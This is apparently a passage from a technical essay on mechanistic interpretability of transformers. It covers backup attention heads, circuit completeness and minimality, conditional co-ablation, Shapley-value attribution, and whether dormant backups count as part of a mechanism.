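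Freezing can also show that two interventions at the same place in a model act through different paths. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) froze the heads' attention weights and let only the information they copy change. When the model's whole internal state at some point was replaced with the state from another prompt, 90% of the effect survived the freezing. When only a direction trained to produce the largest effect was replaced, much of the effect came through the attention weights, outside the intended path. An intervention may therefore change the output without showing that the model normally uses that path.

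Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026), in *Slaying the Hydra*, used an automated circuit search that freezes later heads. In GPT-2 small, noising the name movers as a group lowered the logit difference by 0.14, and noising the backups lowered it by 0.74, so an ordinary search would rank the backups first. When they held various sets of later heads at their original values and averaged the results, the name movers scored 1.16 and the backups 0.60.

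However, freezing more heads did not always produce better circuits. Across five tasks, freezing all the eligible later heads during the search made the circuits worse on every measure in GPT-2 small and Llama-3.1-8B. In Qwen3-1.7B, it made the circuits more specific to the task, but removing them hurt performance on that task less. The researchers cannot explain why it helps in some models and not in others.

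Part of the reason may be that the search and the evaluation measured different things. The search scored heads with their backups frozen, while the evaluation removed the circuit and let the rest of the model respond. A head whose loss the model can compensate for should score high in the first setting and low in the second, just as P in System 3 contributes $x$ by one measure and $0.3x$ by the other. The unnatural states that freezing creates could also have distorted the search's scores, and these experiments can't separate the two explanations.

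## Removing several parts at once

If parts can compensate for one another, an obvious remedy is to remove them together. Wang and colleagues use this idea in two of their three criteria for a good circuit, completeness and minimality. Here $M$ is the whole model, and $F(C)$ is the average logit difference when the heads in a set $C$ run normally, with all other heads mean-ablated. $C \setminus K$ means the heads in $C$ without those in $K$.

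### Completeness and minimality

A circuit $C$ is complete if it keeps matching the whole model when the experimenter damages both in the same way. For every set $K$ of heads in the circuit, the incompleteness score

$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$$

should be small. Suppose that a model runs two identical circuits, either of which is enough. A researcher who has found only one of them will see it reproduce the behaviour perfectly. But if $K$ is that whole circuit, nothing is left of the researcher's account, while the model still works through the other one, and the score is large.

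A circuit is minimal if it contains no idle heads. For every head $v$ there must be some set $K$ of other heads in the circuit for which

$$|F(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\})) - F(C \setminus K)|$$

is large. With $K$ empty, this is the ordinary necessity test. Otherwise it is a necessity test on a system that has already lost some parts. In System 1, removing P changes nothing if $K$ is empty, but turns the output off if $K$ contains B.

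Wang and colleagues needed this freedom for most of their heads. They tested the name movers and six of the eight backups in sequence, removing each head with the earlier ones already removed.

| Head removed, in addition to those above | Logit difference that remains |
|---|---|
| 9.9 | 2.26 |
| 10.0 | 1.91 |
| 9.6 | 2.11 |
| 10.10 | 1.88 |
| 10.6 | 1.65 |
| 10.2 | 1.49 |
| 10.1 | 1.37 |
| 11.2 | 0.95 |
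| 9.7 | 0.81 |

Removing head 9.6 raised the logit difference, probably because later heads more than made up for its contribution. It still passed the minimality test because the score ignores the direction of the change. The other two backups, 9.0 and 11.9, passed only narrowly. With all the name movers and negative heads already removed, removing either one lowered the logit difference from 0.45 to 0.41, about 1% of the intact value. A head needs only one favourable $K$, and the researcher may search for it, so minimality is a fairly easy test to pass.

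Completeness is much harder, because it has to hold for every $K$. The 26 heads have about 67 million subsets, so Wang and colleagues tested only a sample. Random subsets and whole classes of heads gave small scores. A greedy search, which added heads to $K$ one at a time to maximize the score, reached 3.09, or 87% of the model's original logit difference. The sets it found mixed heads from several classes (one was 9.9, 9.6, 5.8, 5.5 and 2.2), and nobody has explained them. So the circuit is incomplete by its discoverers' own criterion. Including the backups did help, though, since a smaller circuit without the backups and negative heads failed even when $K$ was a whole class.

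Both criteria treat Systems 1 and 2 alike. A circuit containing only P fails completeness in either system, because removing P makes the circuit output 0 while the full system still outputs 1. Wang and colleagues wanted an explanation to include both of their duplicate circuits because the model uses both. That reason applies to System 1 but not to System 2, where completeness requires including B even though the intact system doesn't use it.

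### Removing parts and restoring them

Noising removes a part's signal from a normal run, and denoising restores it to an altered one. The two methods give different results, which *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* illustrates with logic gates. Besides OR gates, the paper describes AND gates, which need both inputs, and ADDERs, which sum their inputs. The table gives each gate's output in the paper's toy version, where the ADDER's inputs are worth 1 and 1.5.

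| Gate | Both inputs present | Only input 1 | Only input 2 | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| OR | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| ADDER | 2.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 0 |

Removal starts with both inputs present and takes one away, which changes the output of the AND gate and the ADDER but not that of the OR gate. Restoration starts with neither input and puts one back, which changes the output of the OR gate and the ADDER but not that of the AND gate. Each procedure used alone therefore misses one type of gate, and most circuit searches use only removal.

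How such a search treats an OR gate depends on the algorithm. A greedy search removes the first input and, because the output doesn't change, leaves it out permanently. Removing the second input then makes the output collapse, so the search keeps that one. The order of testing therefore determines which input remains. Methods that estimate each connection's effect with all the others intact find neither input.

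A circuit that reproduces the behaviour with as few connections as possible therefore needs only one input from each OR gate, plus all the inputs of the AND gates and ADDERs. If deleting the circuit is meant to disable the behaviour, the circuit must contain every input of each OR gate and ADDER, but only one input of each AND gate. The paper measures completeness by this deletion test, which is simpler than Wang and colleagues' criterion because it uses a single removal.

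Its proposed method runs both kinds of search and compares the results. It labels connections found only by the removal search as AND, those found only by the restoration search as OR, and those found by both as ADDER. On the Mary-and-John task in GPT-2 small, the OR gates almost always joined heads of the same class, such as several induction heads feeding one S-inhibition head. The AND gates tended to join heads with different jobs. For example, an induction head needed input from both a duplicate token head and a previous token head. This pattern would be expected if OR gates mark interchangeable parts.

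The sorting depends on how well the two searches match. If the removal search returns a much longer list than the restoration search, some ADDER connections will appear only in the longer list and be mislabelled as AND. The researchers therefore make the two lists equally long. This worked acceptably in their checks, but it is an assumption that the lists should be the same length.

### Conditional co-ablation

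Gong and colleagues' method, conditional co-ablation, is for a researcher who already knows the primary heads and wants to find their backups. It measures how much each remaining head matters with the primaries in place, measures it again with the primaries removed, and ranks the heads by the increase.

Let $S$ be the set of primaries, $u$ a candidate head, and $z_K$ the list of logits after the experimenter removes the set $K$. The score is

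$$\text{growth}(u) = \mathcal{E}(z_S - z_{S \cup \{u\}}) - \mathcal{E}(z_\emptyset - z_{\{u\}}).$$

$\mathcal{E}$ measures the size of a change in the logits. If the logit of token $i$ changes by $v_i$, and $p_i$ is the probability that the intact model gives that token, then

$$\mathcal{E}(v) = \sum_i p_i (v_i - \bar{v})^2, \qquad \bar{v} = \sum_i p_i v_i,$$

averaged over prompts. This is a variance, so adding the same amount to every logit, which has no effect on the model's predictions, counts as no change. The measure also needs no right answer, since it covers the whole output.

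Because of the subtraction, a head whose importance doesn't change after the removal scores zero, however important it is. Gong and colleagues did considerably worse at finding backups when they ranked heads only by their effect after the removal.

The proof that single-component measurements can miss a backup, which the three toy systems introduced with a backup that is off, has an odd feature in its original form. Gong and colleagues let the output depend on

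$$q + (1 - q)\,a,$$

where $q$ is 1 while the primaries are present and 0 once they are gone, and $a$ is the activation of the backup, which they set to 1 in the intact model. For zeros and ones this formula is simply "$q$ or $a$", with both parts on. That is System 1. What the paper calls a perfectly dormant backup has the same equations as an active duplicate.

### What the increase adds up

A second result concerns interactions, the part of a joint effect that the separate effects don't account for. Write $\delta_K = z_\emptyset - z_K$ for the effect of removing the set $K$. For two components, the interaction is

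$$I_{\{u,s\}} = \delta_{\{u,s\}} - \delta_{\{u\}} - \delta_{\{s\}}.$$

For larger groups, one subtracts all the smaller interactions as well. Gong and colleagues prove that the change in a head's effect when the primaries go is exactly the sum of every interaction that involves the head and at least one primary:

$$(z_S - z_{S \cup \{u\}}) - \delta_{\{u\}} = \sum_{\emptyset \neq R \subseteq S} I_{R \cup \{u\}}.$$

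In GPT-2 small, we can treat the three name movers as one component and the eight backups as another. Their interaction is the effect of removing both groups minus the effects of removing each alone, which is $1.30 - 0.28 - 0.30 = 0.72$. The backups' effect grows by the same amount when the name movers are removed.

With three separate primaries, the sum of interactions has seven terms, three of them pairs. Testing only pairs can miss a backup. If any one of two primaries and a backup is enough for the output, removing any two of the three changes nothing, and the backup's effect appears only when both primaries are gone. Conditional co-ablation detects such a backup because it removes the primaries together. In GPT-2 small, the larger interactions mattered little, since a version restricted to pairs ranked the backups almost as well. The sum can also hide interactions, because those with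 opposite signs cancel.

### How well it finds the backups

Given the three name movers, conditional co-ablation ranked a randomly chosen backup above a randomly chosen other head 94.1% of the time. The best standard attribution score computed from the intact model did so 66.5% of the time, and single ablation 60.3%. Freezing the model's rescaling steps raised the figure for conditional co-ablation to 98.3%, so rescaling does not explain the result.

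These percentages describe the whole ranking, and the results are weaker at the top of the list. Four of the top eight heads and six of the top twenty were documented backups, though some of the others may be undocumented ones. The gap between 94.1% and 66.5% also exaggerates the benefit of removing the primaries, since the correlation with the name movers' output reached 93% without removing anything. That is compatible with the proof, which is about perfect backups and scores computed from one component at a time, because the backups here are imperfect and a correlation is computed from two heads together.

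Gong and colleagues then checked whether removing any three heads would have given the same result. They searched 5,000 random trios for those that resembled the name movers in how much removing them hurt the task, how far it shifted the output, and how deep they were in the network. When they used the 16 closest matches as the supposed primaries, the ranking's score fell to about 40%, slightly worse than guessing. So the method depends on which heads are missing, not just on the amount of damage.

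It follows that a wrong choice of primaries does real harm, though not every error is equally bad:

- Supplying only one of the three name movers still gave 94%, and two gave 97%.
- Adding one unrelated head to the correct three lowered the figure to 92%, and adding four lowered it to 74%.
- Supplying the S-inhibition heads instead gave 69%, and the induction heads 36%.

A researcher who is unsure about a head should therefore leave it out. But the method doesn't identify the primaries it starts from, and Gong and colleagues treat finding them as a separate problem. A necessity test may not solve that problem, because complete backups would stop it from finding the primaries. Researchers found the name movers by measuring direct effects. In System 2, a researcher who mistakenly supplied B as the primary would find that P's effect grows from 0 to 1 once B is removed, and would report P as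 the backup.

### Completing the circuit, and the cost

Finding the backups should also make the circuit more complete. Gong and colleagues tested this for one choice of $K$, the three name movers. They removed those heads from the full model and from the circuit alone, measured how much the logit difference fell in each case, and calculated the gap between the two drops.

| Circuit | Gap |
|---|---|
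| Without backups | 0.47 |
| With eight random heads added | 0.50 |
| With the documented backups | 0.30 |
| With the top eight from conditional co-ablation | 0.24 |
| With the eight heads that matter most after the removal | 0.18 |

The method halves the gap, a larger reduction than the documented backups give. The set in the last row reduces the gap even further, although it contains only one documented backup. A small gap for a single $K$ therefore doesn't show that the added heads are the right ones, and requiring one is much weaker than Wang and colleagues' criterion.

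The evidence outside this one documented case is thinner. Gong and colleagues ran 12 further tests, covering four kinds of primary, to compare their scores with how much repair each head did. The two agreed in direction in 11 of the 12 tests, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12. In eight other models, they removed the four strongest induction heads together with ten heads chosen by the method. This did more damage in all eight models than removing the same four with ten random heads. In three of the models, removing the four with the next ten strongest induction heads did even more damage.

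The method needs only two runs per candidate plus one shared run, or 283 runs for the 141 candidates in GPT-2 small. Testing every pair of a candidate and a primary would take 567. Scoring the 1,024 heads of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model took six minutes on one graphics processor. Testing every subset would take 2,048 runs for the eleven name movers and backups alone, and about a trillion for 40 heads.

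### A circuit with no backup to be found

Redundancy is not universal, even within one model. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle, 2026) studied how four models predict a word for a person or a thing. "The victim was examined by the" calls for a person, while "The victim was blinded by the" calls for something like a flash. In each model, the paper found a circuit that restored at least 85% of the difference between such sentences. Disrupting just the 20 highest-ranked groups of connections left less than 10% of it.

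To look for backups, the researchers deleted each circuit and ran the same search on what remained. In every model, the best replacement restored less than 0.05% of the difference. When they deleted only the top 20 groups, the best replacement restored between 2% and 6%. One of the four models was GPT-2 small, which has backups for copying a name but seems to have none for this choice.

Punzo and colleagues caution that the search could miss redundancy spread thinly over many connections, or a backup that another dataset would reveal. In addition, one of the most important connections in their circuits runs from the input to the first MLP layer, early enough that any backup may depend on it too. Deleting such a connection resembles switching off X in System 1, which stops both P and B. The deleted circuits were also large, so they may already have contained the backups. The result is evidence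 against a compact replacement that works independently of the original circuit, but it doesn't show that nothing could take over.

### Effects that add up to too little

Kendiukhov (2026), in *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy*, reports the opposite of GPT-2 small's pattern in Geneformer, a transformer trained on gene activity in single cells. Kendiukhov used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a network's activations into thousands of features, and silenced related features singly and together. Silencing two at once had, on average, 0.74 times the summed effect of silencing each alone. For three features from the same biological pathway, the ratio was 0.59. Of 5,000 measured effects on later features, 94.1% were smaller than the sum of the separate effects and seven were larger.

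Kendiukhov interprets this as redundancy, which is right in the sense that the features' separate effects overlap. But it isn't the kind of redundancy that makes a necessary part look unnecessary when it is removed alone. Parts that cover for each other give a ratio above 1, like the 1.9 for the name movers and backups. An AND gate gives a ratio below 1. Removing either input lowers the output by 1, and removing both also lowers it by 1, so the ratio of the joint effect to the sum of the separate effects is 0.5.

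The third feature fits the same pattern, since silencing it after the first two added almost nothing. In an OR gate with three inputs, removing the last one would do all the damage. Kendiukhov concludes that the model has no gates that need several features at once, but such gates would give these results. So would a floor, if silencing one or two features already pushed the later ones nearly as low as they can go. Either way, single removals in this model overstate the features' joint importance, whereas in GPT-2 small they understated it.

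### Dividing the credit

A researcher can average over all combinations of parts instead of looking for particular ones. Keinan, Sandbank and colleagues did this in *Fair Attribution of Functional Contribution in Artificial and Biological Networks* (2004) with the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a group's earnings among its members. They applied it to a neurophysiological model and to data from experiments that reversibly deactivate parts of a system. A companion paper, *Fair localization of function via multi-lesion analysis* (Keinan, Kaufman and colleagues, 2004), starts from the premise that locating a function causally requires lesions of several parts.

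Start with every part removed, and put the parts back one at a time. Each part gets credit for the change in the output when it returns. Because the credit depends on the order, the Shapley value averages it over all possible orders. For a system of $n$ parts, let $v(K)$ be the output when only the parts in $K$ are present. Part $i$ then receives

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n!} \sum_{\text{orders}} \left[ v(K_i \cup \{i\}) - v(K_i) \right],$$

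where $K_i$ contains the parts that came back before $i$. The values always add up to the difference between the intact output and the output with everything removed.

In both systems, the first part to return turns the output on and gets 1, while the second doesn't change the output and gets 0. Each part therefore averages one half over the two orders. In System 2, B comes on when it returns first because P is absent.

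| | Nothing removed | B or N removed | P removed | Both removed | Value of P | Value of B or N |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System 1 (overdetermination) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | ½ | ½ |
| System 2 (preemption) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | ½ | ½ |
| System 3 (opposition) | $0.3x$ | $x$ | 0 | 0 | $0.65x$ | $-0.35x$ |

The method distinguishes a counterweight from a backup, because N's value is negative. But in System 2 it gives half the credit to a part that did nothing in the intact system. The same happens in milder form in GPT-2 small. We can again treat the name movers and the backups as two parts, and average each group's effect with the other present and with it removed. The name movers then receive 0.64 and the backups 0.66, although the name movers' direct contribution in the intact model is more than four times as large.

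This problem also affects measures other than the Shapley value. The first four columns of the table list every possible removal, and they are identical for Systems 1 and 2. Any measure that depends only on the output after removals must therefore be the same for both, including the incompleteness and minimality scores, the interactions and the growth score of conditional co-ablation. More computing power would not help. *Who Does What in Deep Learning* (Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues, 2025) extends the Shapley approach to modern networks with thousands of outputs, but an active duplicate and a dormant backup still give the same results under every combination of removals.

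Recording B distinguishes System 1 from System 2. When the input is on and nothing has been removed, B is on in System 1 and off in System 2. Comparing this recording with one made after removing P also distinguishes them, because B stays on in System 1 but switches from off to on in System 2.

If the primary might be blocking an active backup's signal further along, the experimenter has to record how much the backup contributes to the output, not just whether it is active. By that measure, the eight backups in GPT-2 small, as a group, were already contributing to the output but also had some capacity in reserve.

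## Whether a dormant backup belongs to the mechanism

Suppose an experimenter has measured everything measurable in System 2. With the input on, P produces the output and B is off. If the experimenter removes P, B comes on and the output continues. Even when all the facts about the system are known, people can disagree about whether B belongs to the mechanism for the output.

A dormant backup, as the term is used here, is a part that contributes nothing to the behaviour along any path while the intact system produces it, but that would produce the behaviour if the primary failed and nothing else changed. The first condition excludes active duplicates, such as B in System 1, and the second excludes parts that could do the job only after further training or growth.

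A part can belong to a mechanism even if it is inactive or unnecessary. Craver and colleagues count a bicycle's bottom bracket as a component, although it is inactive, and both kidneys, although neither is necessary on its own. A dormant backup, B, is both inactive and unnecessary, and so is C, a part that copies B but feeds into nothing. B differs from C only in what it would do in a situation that has not arisen.

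### Reasons to leave it out

A mechanism is always a mechanism for something, and Craver and colleagues compare one stripped of its activities to a stopped clock. We can say which parts belong to a stopped clock only by thinking of it running and asking which parts matter to that. If the clock also contains a spare spring that nothing ever winds, the spare doesn't count as a part by this test, because the clock doesn't run on it, even though we can imagine it doing so.

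Povich and Craver, in *Mechanistic Levels, Reduction, and Emergence*, define a component as a part whose activities contribute to the behaviour of the whole. B in System 2 has no activity to contribute. B also doesn't lie between input and output. The input feeds into B, but P cancels its effect, so B is off whether the input is on or off.

A similar argument can be made from timing. In *The Metaphysics of Constitutive Mechanistic Phenomena*, Marie Kaiser and Beate Krickel (2016) write that a cause and its effect occur at different times, whereas whatever constitutes a phenomenon occurs at the same time as the phenomenon. An activity that B never performs does not occur at any time, so on their view it cannot constitute the phenomenon.

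Craver's original criterion also restricted the experiments to the conditions that the explanation concerns. If we are explaining why GPT-2 small predicts "Mary" in a particular sentence, those conditions include three working name movers. To show that a dormant backup can produce the behaviour, an experimenter must first remove the primary component, which changes those conditions.

Finally, if B counts as part of the mechanism, it is hard to say which other backups to leave out. A right-handed person who loses the use of that hand can learn to write with the left, but the left hand is not part of the mechanism by which that person writes today. The second condition excludes the left hand because it needs practice, but there may still be many parts that could step in without practice. Gupta and colleagues found 34 heads that helped make up for a single removal in their largest Pythia model.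 If they had removed those 34 as well, others might have responded, and the definition of a dormant backup gives no reason to stop after any particular round of removals.

### Reasons to count it

A hospital has a generator that starts when the mains supply fails. The mains supply is enough to explain why the lights are on today, but an explanation of why they never go out has to include the generator, even if it has not run for years. If the thing to be explained is a stable capacity, the backup seems to be part of the explanation.

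Philosophers of mechanism explain stability by organisation. Povich and Craver retell Herbert Simon's parable of two watchmakers whose customers keep interrupting them. One holds every piece in place until the watch is finished, and loses all her work at each interruption. The other assembles stable units first and loses only the unit she is working on. Povich and Craver conclude that we should expect systems that stay stable under random challenges to have separable parts. Keeping a spare is another way to organise a system to withstand damage.

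A second argument is that leaving the backups out of a circuit for GPT-2 small leads to wrong predictions about what would happen if the name movers failed. Gong and colleagues conclude that a single circuit for the intact model cannot be the causal explanation of a model that repairs itself. In their view, the explanation must describe how causal responsibility reorganises when something disrupts the circuit.

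This argument does not show that B belongs to the mechanism. Predicting what the damaged system will do requires knowing about B, but we can know about B even if it is not part of the mechanism. Similarly, the causal model of System 2 must include B when we apply the Halpern-Pearl definition, but that does not make B a cause. People who exclude dormant backups from the mechanism can accept that a full description of the network has to include them.

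### Backups that evolution keeps as backups

Another argument for including the backup in the mechanism starts from why the backup exists. Natural selection does little to preserve a gene that does nothing while another gene works, because mutations that break it do no immediate harm. Over many generations, such a gene should decay. Two genes that do the same job equally well cannot both last indefinitely unless something makes them unequal.

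Wagner (1997), in *Redundant Gene Functions and Natural Selection*, finds that selection can substantially slow the loss of genetic redundancy, because individuals with redundant genes have fewer offspring with harmful mutations. This holds even in small populations where individuals differ little in how redundant their genes are.

Martin Nowak and colleagues published models in the same year in which selection keeps the spare permanently. In a simple model of this kind, gene A does a vital job and gene B can do it slightly less well. Individuals with a working A have a fitness of 1, whether or not B works. Those with only a working B have a fitness of $1 - s$, and those with neither die. In each generation, mutation breaks a fraction $u_A$ of the working copies of A and $u_B$ of the working copies of B, and reproduction shuffles the two genes at random.

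Let $x$ be the share of individuals with a working A. Among individuals with a working B, the share $1 - x$ have to rely on it, so their average fitness is $1 - (1 - x)s$. Each gene holds steady when its carriers' advantage over the population's average fitness, $W$, exactly offsets mutation:

$$1 - u_A = W, \qquad [1 - (1 - x)s](1 - u_B) = W.$$

Mutation rates are tiny, so setting these equal gives

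$$1 - x \approx \frac{u_A - u_B}{s}.$$

Suppose that mutation breaks 2 in 100,000 copies of gene A per generation and 1 in 100,000 copies of its backup, B, and that relying on B reduces fitness by 1%. Then A is broken in 0.1% of individuals, and B stays intact in about 99%. Selection keeps B because of the 0.1% that rely on it, although B does nothing in the rest. If B mutates at least as often as A, no such balance exists and the population loses B.

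If a gene has persisted because it covers for another, covering is arguably its function. It then seems natural to count the gene as part of the mechanism for the job it covers. There are three difficulties with this step.

The model shows that selection can preserve a backup, but it does not show that selection has preserved any particular one. Most pairs of duplicated genes stop being able to compensate for each other as they diverge, although selection seems to stabilise the overlap in some pairs. A harmless knockout is not evidence of such selection, because the knockout would also be harmless if the overlap were left over from a recent duplication.

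A component can also have a function without performing it. A fire sprinkler's function is to put out fires, even in a building that never burns, but it plays no part in what happens there on an ordinary day.

The argument does not carry over to transformers, which compensate for lost components even when training never removed any. Rushing and Nanda caution that self-repair may be a by-product. A backup head may therefore be able to cover for a name mover without having that as its function.

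### One mechanism for the performance, another for the capacity

The reasons for excluding a dormant backup from the mechanism mostly concern what happens on a given occasion, and the reasons for including it mostly concern what the system would do on other occasions. An obvious compromise is to treat the behavior on one occasion and the capacity to behave that way on others as two phenomena with two mechanisms. The mechanism by which GPT-2 small predicted "Mary" in one sentence then leaves out any part that was dormant at the time. The mechanism for its capacity to keep predicting "Mary" after losing the name mover heads includes whatever would take over.

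This compromise relies on a principle that most philosophers of mechanism accept. As Kaiser and Krickel put it, a mechanism consists only of what is relevant to its phenomenon, so how we characterise the phenomenon determines which parts belong. The principle is sometimes called Glennan's law, after Stuart Glennan.

But it is doubtful whether a capacity is the right kind of phenomenon. A capacity is a disposition to behave in a certain way under certain conditions, like the fragility of a glass that never breaks. An occurrent actually takes place. The *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* review of Krickel's later book, *The Mechanical World*, explains that occurrents have beginnings, ends and other parts spread over time. A heart, by contrast, is wholly present at each moment it exists.

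Kaiser and Krickel deny that constitutive mechanistic explanations explain dispositions. They argue that the phenomena explained are "object-involving occurrents", each consisting of a particular object and a process, event or state it is involved in, such as one rat finding its way through a maze. If they are right, the robust capacity is not a phenomenon that any mechanism could constitute, including the larger one.

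A defender of the compromise could restate the capacity as a series of occurrences. When GPT-2 small predicts "Mary" after an experimenter has removed the name movers, that is a particular process, and the backups take part in it. This keeps dispositions out of the account, but it implies that a spare that never has to act belongs to no mechanism. That is awkward for anyone who wants to count a hospital's backup generator as part of a mechanism before the first power cut.

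The defender could also appeal to Kaiser and Krickel's own requirement that an account of phenomena fit how life scientists describe the things they successfully explain. In *Robust neuronal dynamics in premotor cortex during motor planning*, Li and colleagues try to explain how a plan withstands disturbance in mice. By this standard, a capacity to withstand damage has a good claim to be a phenomenon, even if philosophers find it hard to say what a capacity is.

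### Does this settle the dispute or rename it?

The compromise settles some disagreements about B, because two researchers who disagree may be explaining different things. Kaiser and Krickel treat protein synthesis in the same way. One explanation traces the causes that lead to a finished protein, and another describes the parts of the cell at work while it makes the protein. They conclude that the explanations do not compete, because they explain two phenomena, an end result and a process.

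The dispute returns, though, when we ask which failures the capacity has to survive. One way to be exact is to list the removals and include in the mechanism every part that operates in at least one run where the behaviour survives. For System 2, a list containing only "remove nothing" gives P alone, and adding "remove P" gives P and B. GPT-2 small has 144 heads, so there are 144 ways to remove one head and 10,296 ways to remove two, and each could add further parts. The mechanism for the robust capacity is therefore undefined until somebody specifies the list.

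A list removes the worry about where to stop, but researchers still need a basis for choosing what goes on it. They could use the failures that really happen. Genes mutate at measurable rates, and strokes damage some areas of the brain more often than others, so biologists could draw up a list without choosing it to suit their conclusions. Trained transformers in normal use don't lose heads, so their list would contain only the intact run, and a dormant head would belong to no mechanism until a researcher intervened. Anyone who finds this too strict can choose a longer list, but should say so.

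We can describe System 2 as one mechanism with a spare or as two mechanisms with a switch between them, and the choice may be only a matter of wording. No experiment would favour one description over the other. The switch, P's suppression of B, also operates in the intact system, although there it affects only B.

The phenomenon to be explained can also be a type of performance, which lies between a single performance and the capacity to survive damage. Craver and colleagues developed their account for particular occurrences and say it has yet to be extended to types of mechanism. "Predicting the indirect object" is a type that covers many ordinary sentences. A part that is idle in one sentence may contribute in another in the intact system, and it would then belong to the mechanism for the type without any appeal to damage. Researchers can check this by running the intact system on more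 inputs, and it makes sense to do so before calling a part dormant.

### Four cases

The table applies two definitions of the phenomenon, as a performance and as a capacity, to four parts. People who always exclude inactive parts will accept the results for the performance, people who always include backups will accept the results for the capacity, and the compromise is to accept both.

| Part | In the intact system | Mechanism for the performance | Mechanism for the capacity to survive the primary's loss |
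|---|---|---|---|
| Backup heads in GPT-2 small | contribute 0.57 to a logit difference of 2.57 | in | in |
| Counterweight, such as head 10.7 | lowers the output | depends on how precisely we describe the output | in, but not as a backup |
| Opposite side of the mouse premotor cortex | holds the plan too | in | in, for mice in which it can hold the plan alone |
| Gene *act-3* in the worm's intestine | off | out | in, for some ways of losing *act-5* |

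Together, the backup heads supply about a fifth of the logit difference while the name movers are working, so they belong to the mechanism even on the strict view. The dose experiments also support including them, since five of the seven backups that Ahmad and colleagues tested behaved like counterweights.

Only the extra contribution that the group makes after the removal is held in reserve, and that extra part belongs only to the mechanism for the capacity. The verdict also differs between heads, because heads 9.0 and 9.7 cannot respond to the removal and so have no reserve.

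Head 10.7 is active in the intact model, but it works against the answer. Whether it belongs to the mechanism depends on how precisely we describe the behaviour. If we want to explain why the logit difference is 2.57, we have to include the head, because the number would be different without it. If we only want to explain why the model prefers "Mary", we can say that it does so in spite of head 10.7.

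A counterweight also makes the output more robust without taking over. In System 3, with a further $5x$ from other components, removing P lowers the output by about 6%. If N had never existed, removing P would lower the output from $6x$ to $5x$, a loss of about 17%. N therefore belongs, as a damper, to the mechanism that keeps the output steady, even though it could not produce the output by itself.

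The strongest counterweights in the true-or-false experiments oppose whatever the core promotes, so they would not stand in for a core that was simply missing. Ahmad and colleagues followed one such neuron in each of four models. Summed over true and false statements, the Qwen neuron's contribution to the right answer went from −5.7 in the intact model to +8.7 as they pushed the core further and further past reversal. The other three neurons also changed sign. But according to the fitted lines, all four still opposed the right answer when the core carried no information, and supported it only once the core was pushing towards the wrong one.

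Li and colleagues found that each side of the premotor cortex could maintain the planning activity without the other. The two sides are therefore more like the kidneys, which Craver and colleagues call "actively redundant", than like System 2. Both are active while an undisturbed mouse waits, so the strict view gives no reason to exclude either, provided that the activity on each side contributes to the movement.

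When the researchers silenced one hemisphere, signals from the other restored its plan. If those signals matter only after a disturbance, the hemisphere that sends them is active but one of its activities is dormant. Mechanisms consist of activities as well as parts, so we have to ask separately whether each activity belongs to the mechanism. The answer also varies between mice, since in some of Chen and colleagues' animals the right hemisphere could not keep the plan without the left.

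The closest match to System 2 is *act-3*, which becomes active in the worm's intestine when certain mutations disable *act-5*. In a normal worm, *act-3* contributes nothing there, so it is not part of the mechanism by which the intestine normally works, but it is part of the mechanism in those mutants.

Even here, "would take over if the primary failed" is too imprecise. If the worm's response depends on faulty mRNA, as the one in zebrafish does, deleting the whole of *act-5* would leave *act-3* off in the intestine, although the primary would be just as completely lost. So *act-3* backs up *act-5* against some failures and not others, and the list of failures has to record how the primary fails as well as which part fails. It is also unclear whether evolution kept *act-3* for this purpose, since its sequence may just be similar enough to respond.

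Only one of the four is truly dormant. Dormancy may not be rare, though, because researchers are least likely to notice a part that does nothing in the intact system.

### Finding, editing and removing a mechanism

How much membership matters in practice depends on what a researcher claims to have done.

Researchers who claim to have found the mechanism for a behaviour are usually claiming to explain how the system performs it, so they have to identify the parts that operate and show how those parts produce the output. They can leave out a dormant backup without error, and including it can mislead readers into assuming that the system uses it. However, they would need to include dormant backups to claim that the circuit explains how the system behaves when damaged.

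Someone who edits a mechanism needs to know what keeps the backup off. Suppose that a component P writes "Mary" to the residual stream along with a signal that a name has been copied, and that its backup B copies the right name only if this signal is missing. If an editor makes P write "John" but still send the signal, the model outputs "John". If the editor silences P, the signal disappears too, and B supplies "Mary". Both edits stop P from writing "Mary", but only the first changes the output. Listing B as a member of the mechanism would not predict this difference without a description of how B responds to P. No one has yet tested whether the backup heads in GPT-2 small use such a signal.

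When researchers claim to have removed a mechanism, they nearly always mean that the model can no longer do what the mechanism did. Deleting a harmful ability therefore fails if other components can still produce it. Ahmad and colleagues note that people use ablation to evaluate unlearning, the deliberate removal of knowledge from a model. Such an evaluation has to count dormant backups, whether or not philosophers consider them part of the mechanism, and test the model's behaviour after the removal.

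This is demanding in GPT-2 small, which still prefers "Mary" after losing all eleven name movers and backups. The choice of backups matters too. Gong and colleagues removed the name movers together with the eight heads their method ranked highest, and compared the result with removing the name movers and the documented backups. The two logit differences were 0.99 apart, not much closer than the 1.24 they found with eight random heads. The predicted probabilities agreed better. On a standard measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities, the method's heads scored 0.17 and the random heads 0.47.

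On unrelated text, removing the name movers and the documented backups changed the model's predictions by 0.09 on the same measure, compared with 0.24 for removing the name movers and eight random heads. An experimenter can therefore remove the known backups from this model without much harm to its other behavior, but that is still not enough to remove the ability.
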